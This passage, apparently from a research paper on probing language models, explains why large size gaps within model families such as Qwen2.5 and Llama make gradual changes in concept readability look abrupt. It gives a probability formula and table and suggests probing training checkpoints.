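Most model families also have large gaps between sizes. Suppose a concept goes from unreadable to fully readable as model size doubles, and this doubling is equally likely to begin anywhere on a logarithmic scale. If each model is R times as large as the one before, with R at least 2, the chance that some model falls inside this range is log 2 / log R.

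| Neighbouring sizes | Ratio | Chance of a model inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | 2.3 | 84% |
| Llama 2 13B and 70B | 5.4 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 8.8 | 32% |

With size gaps like those in the Llama families, even a fairly gradual change would look like a jump more often than not. A single intermediate model would also be weak evidence, because its score could reflect an unlucky random initialization. There may be no suitable model above the largest released size, where a developer most needs the warning.

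Developers can partly fill these gaps by probing checkpoints of the large model while it trains. If loss determines when a concept becomes readable, as it seems to for some abilities, an early checkpoint can stand in for a smaller model that nobody has trained. The abrupt change in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy network suggests that developers could still get little warning before a concept becomes readable.
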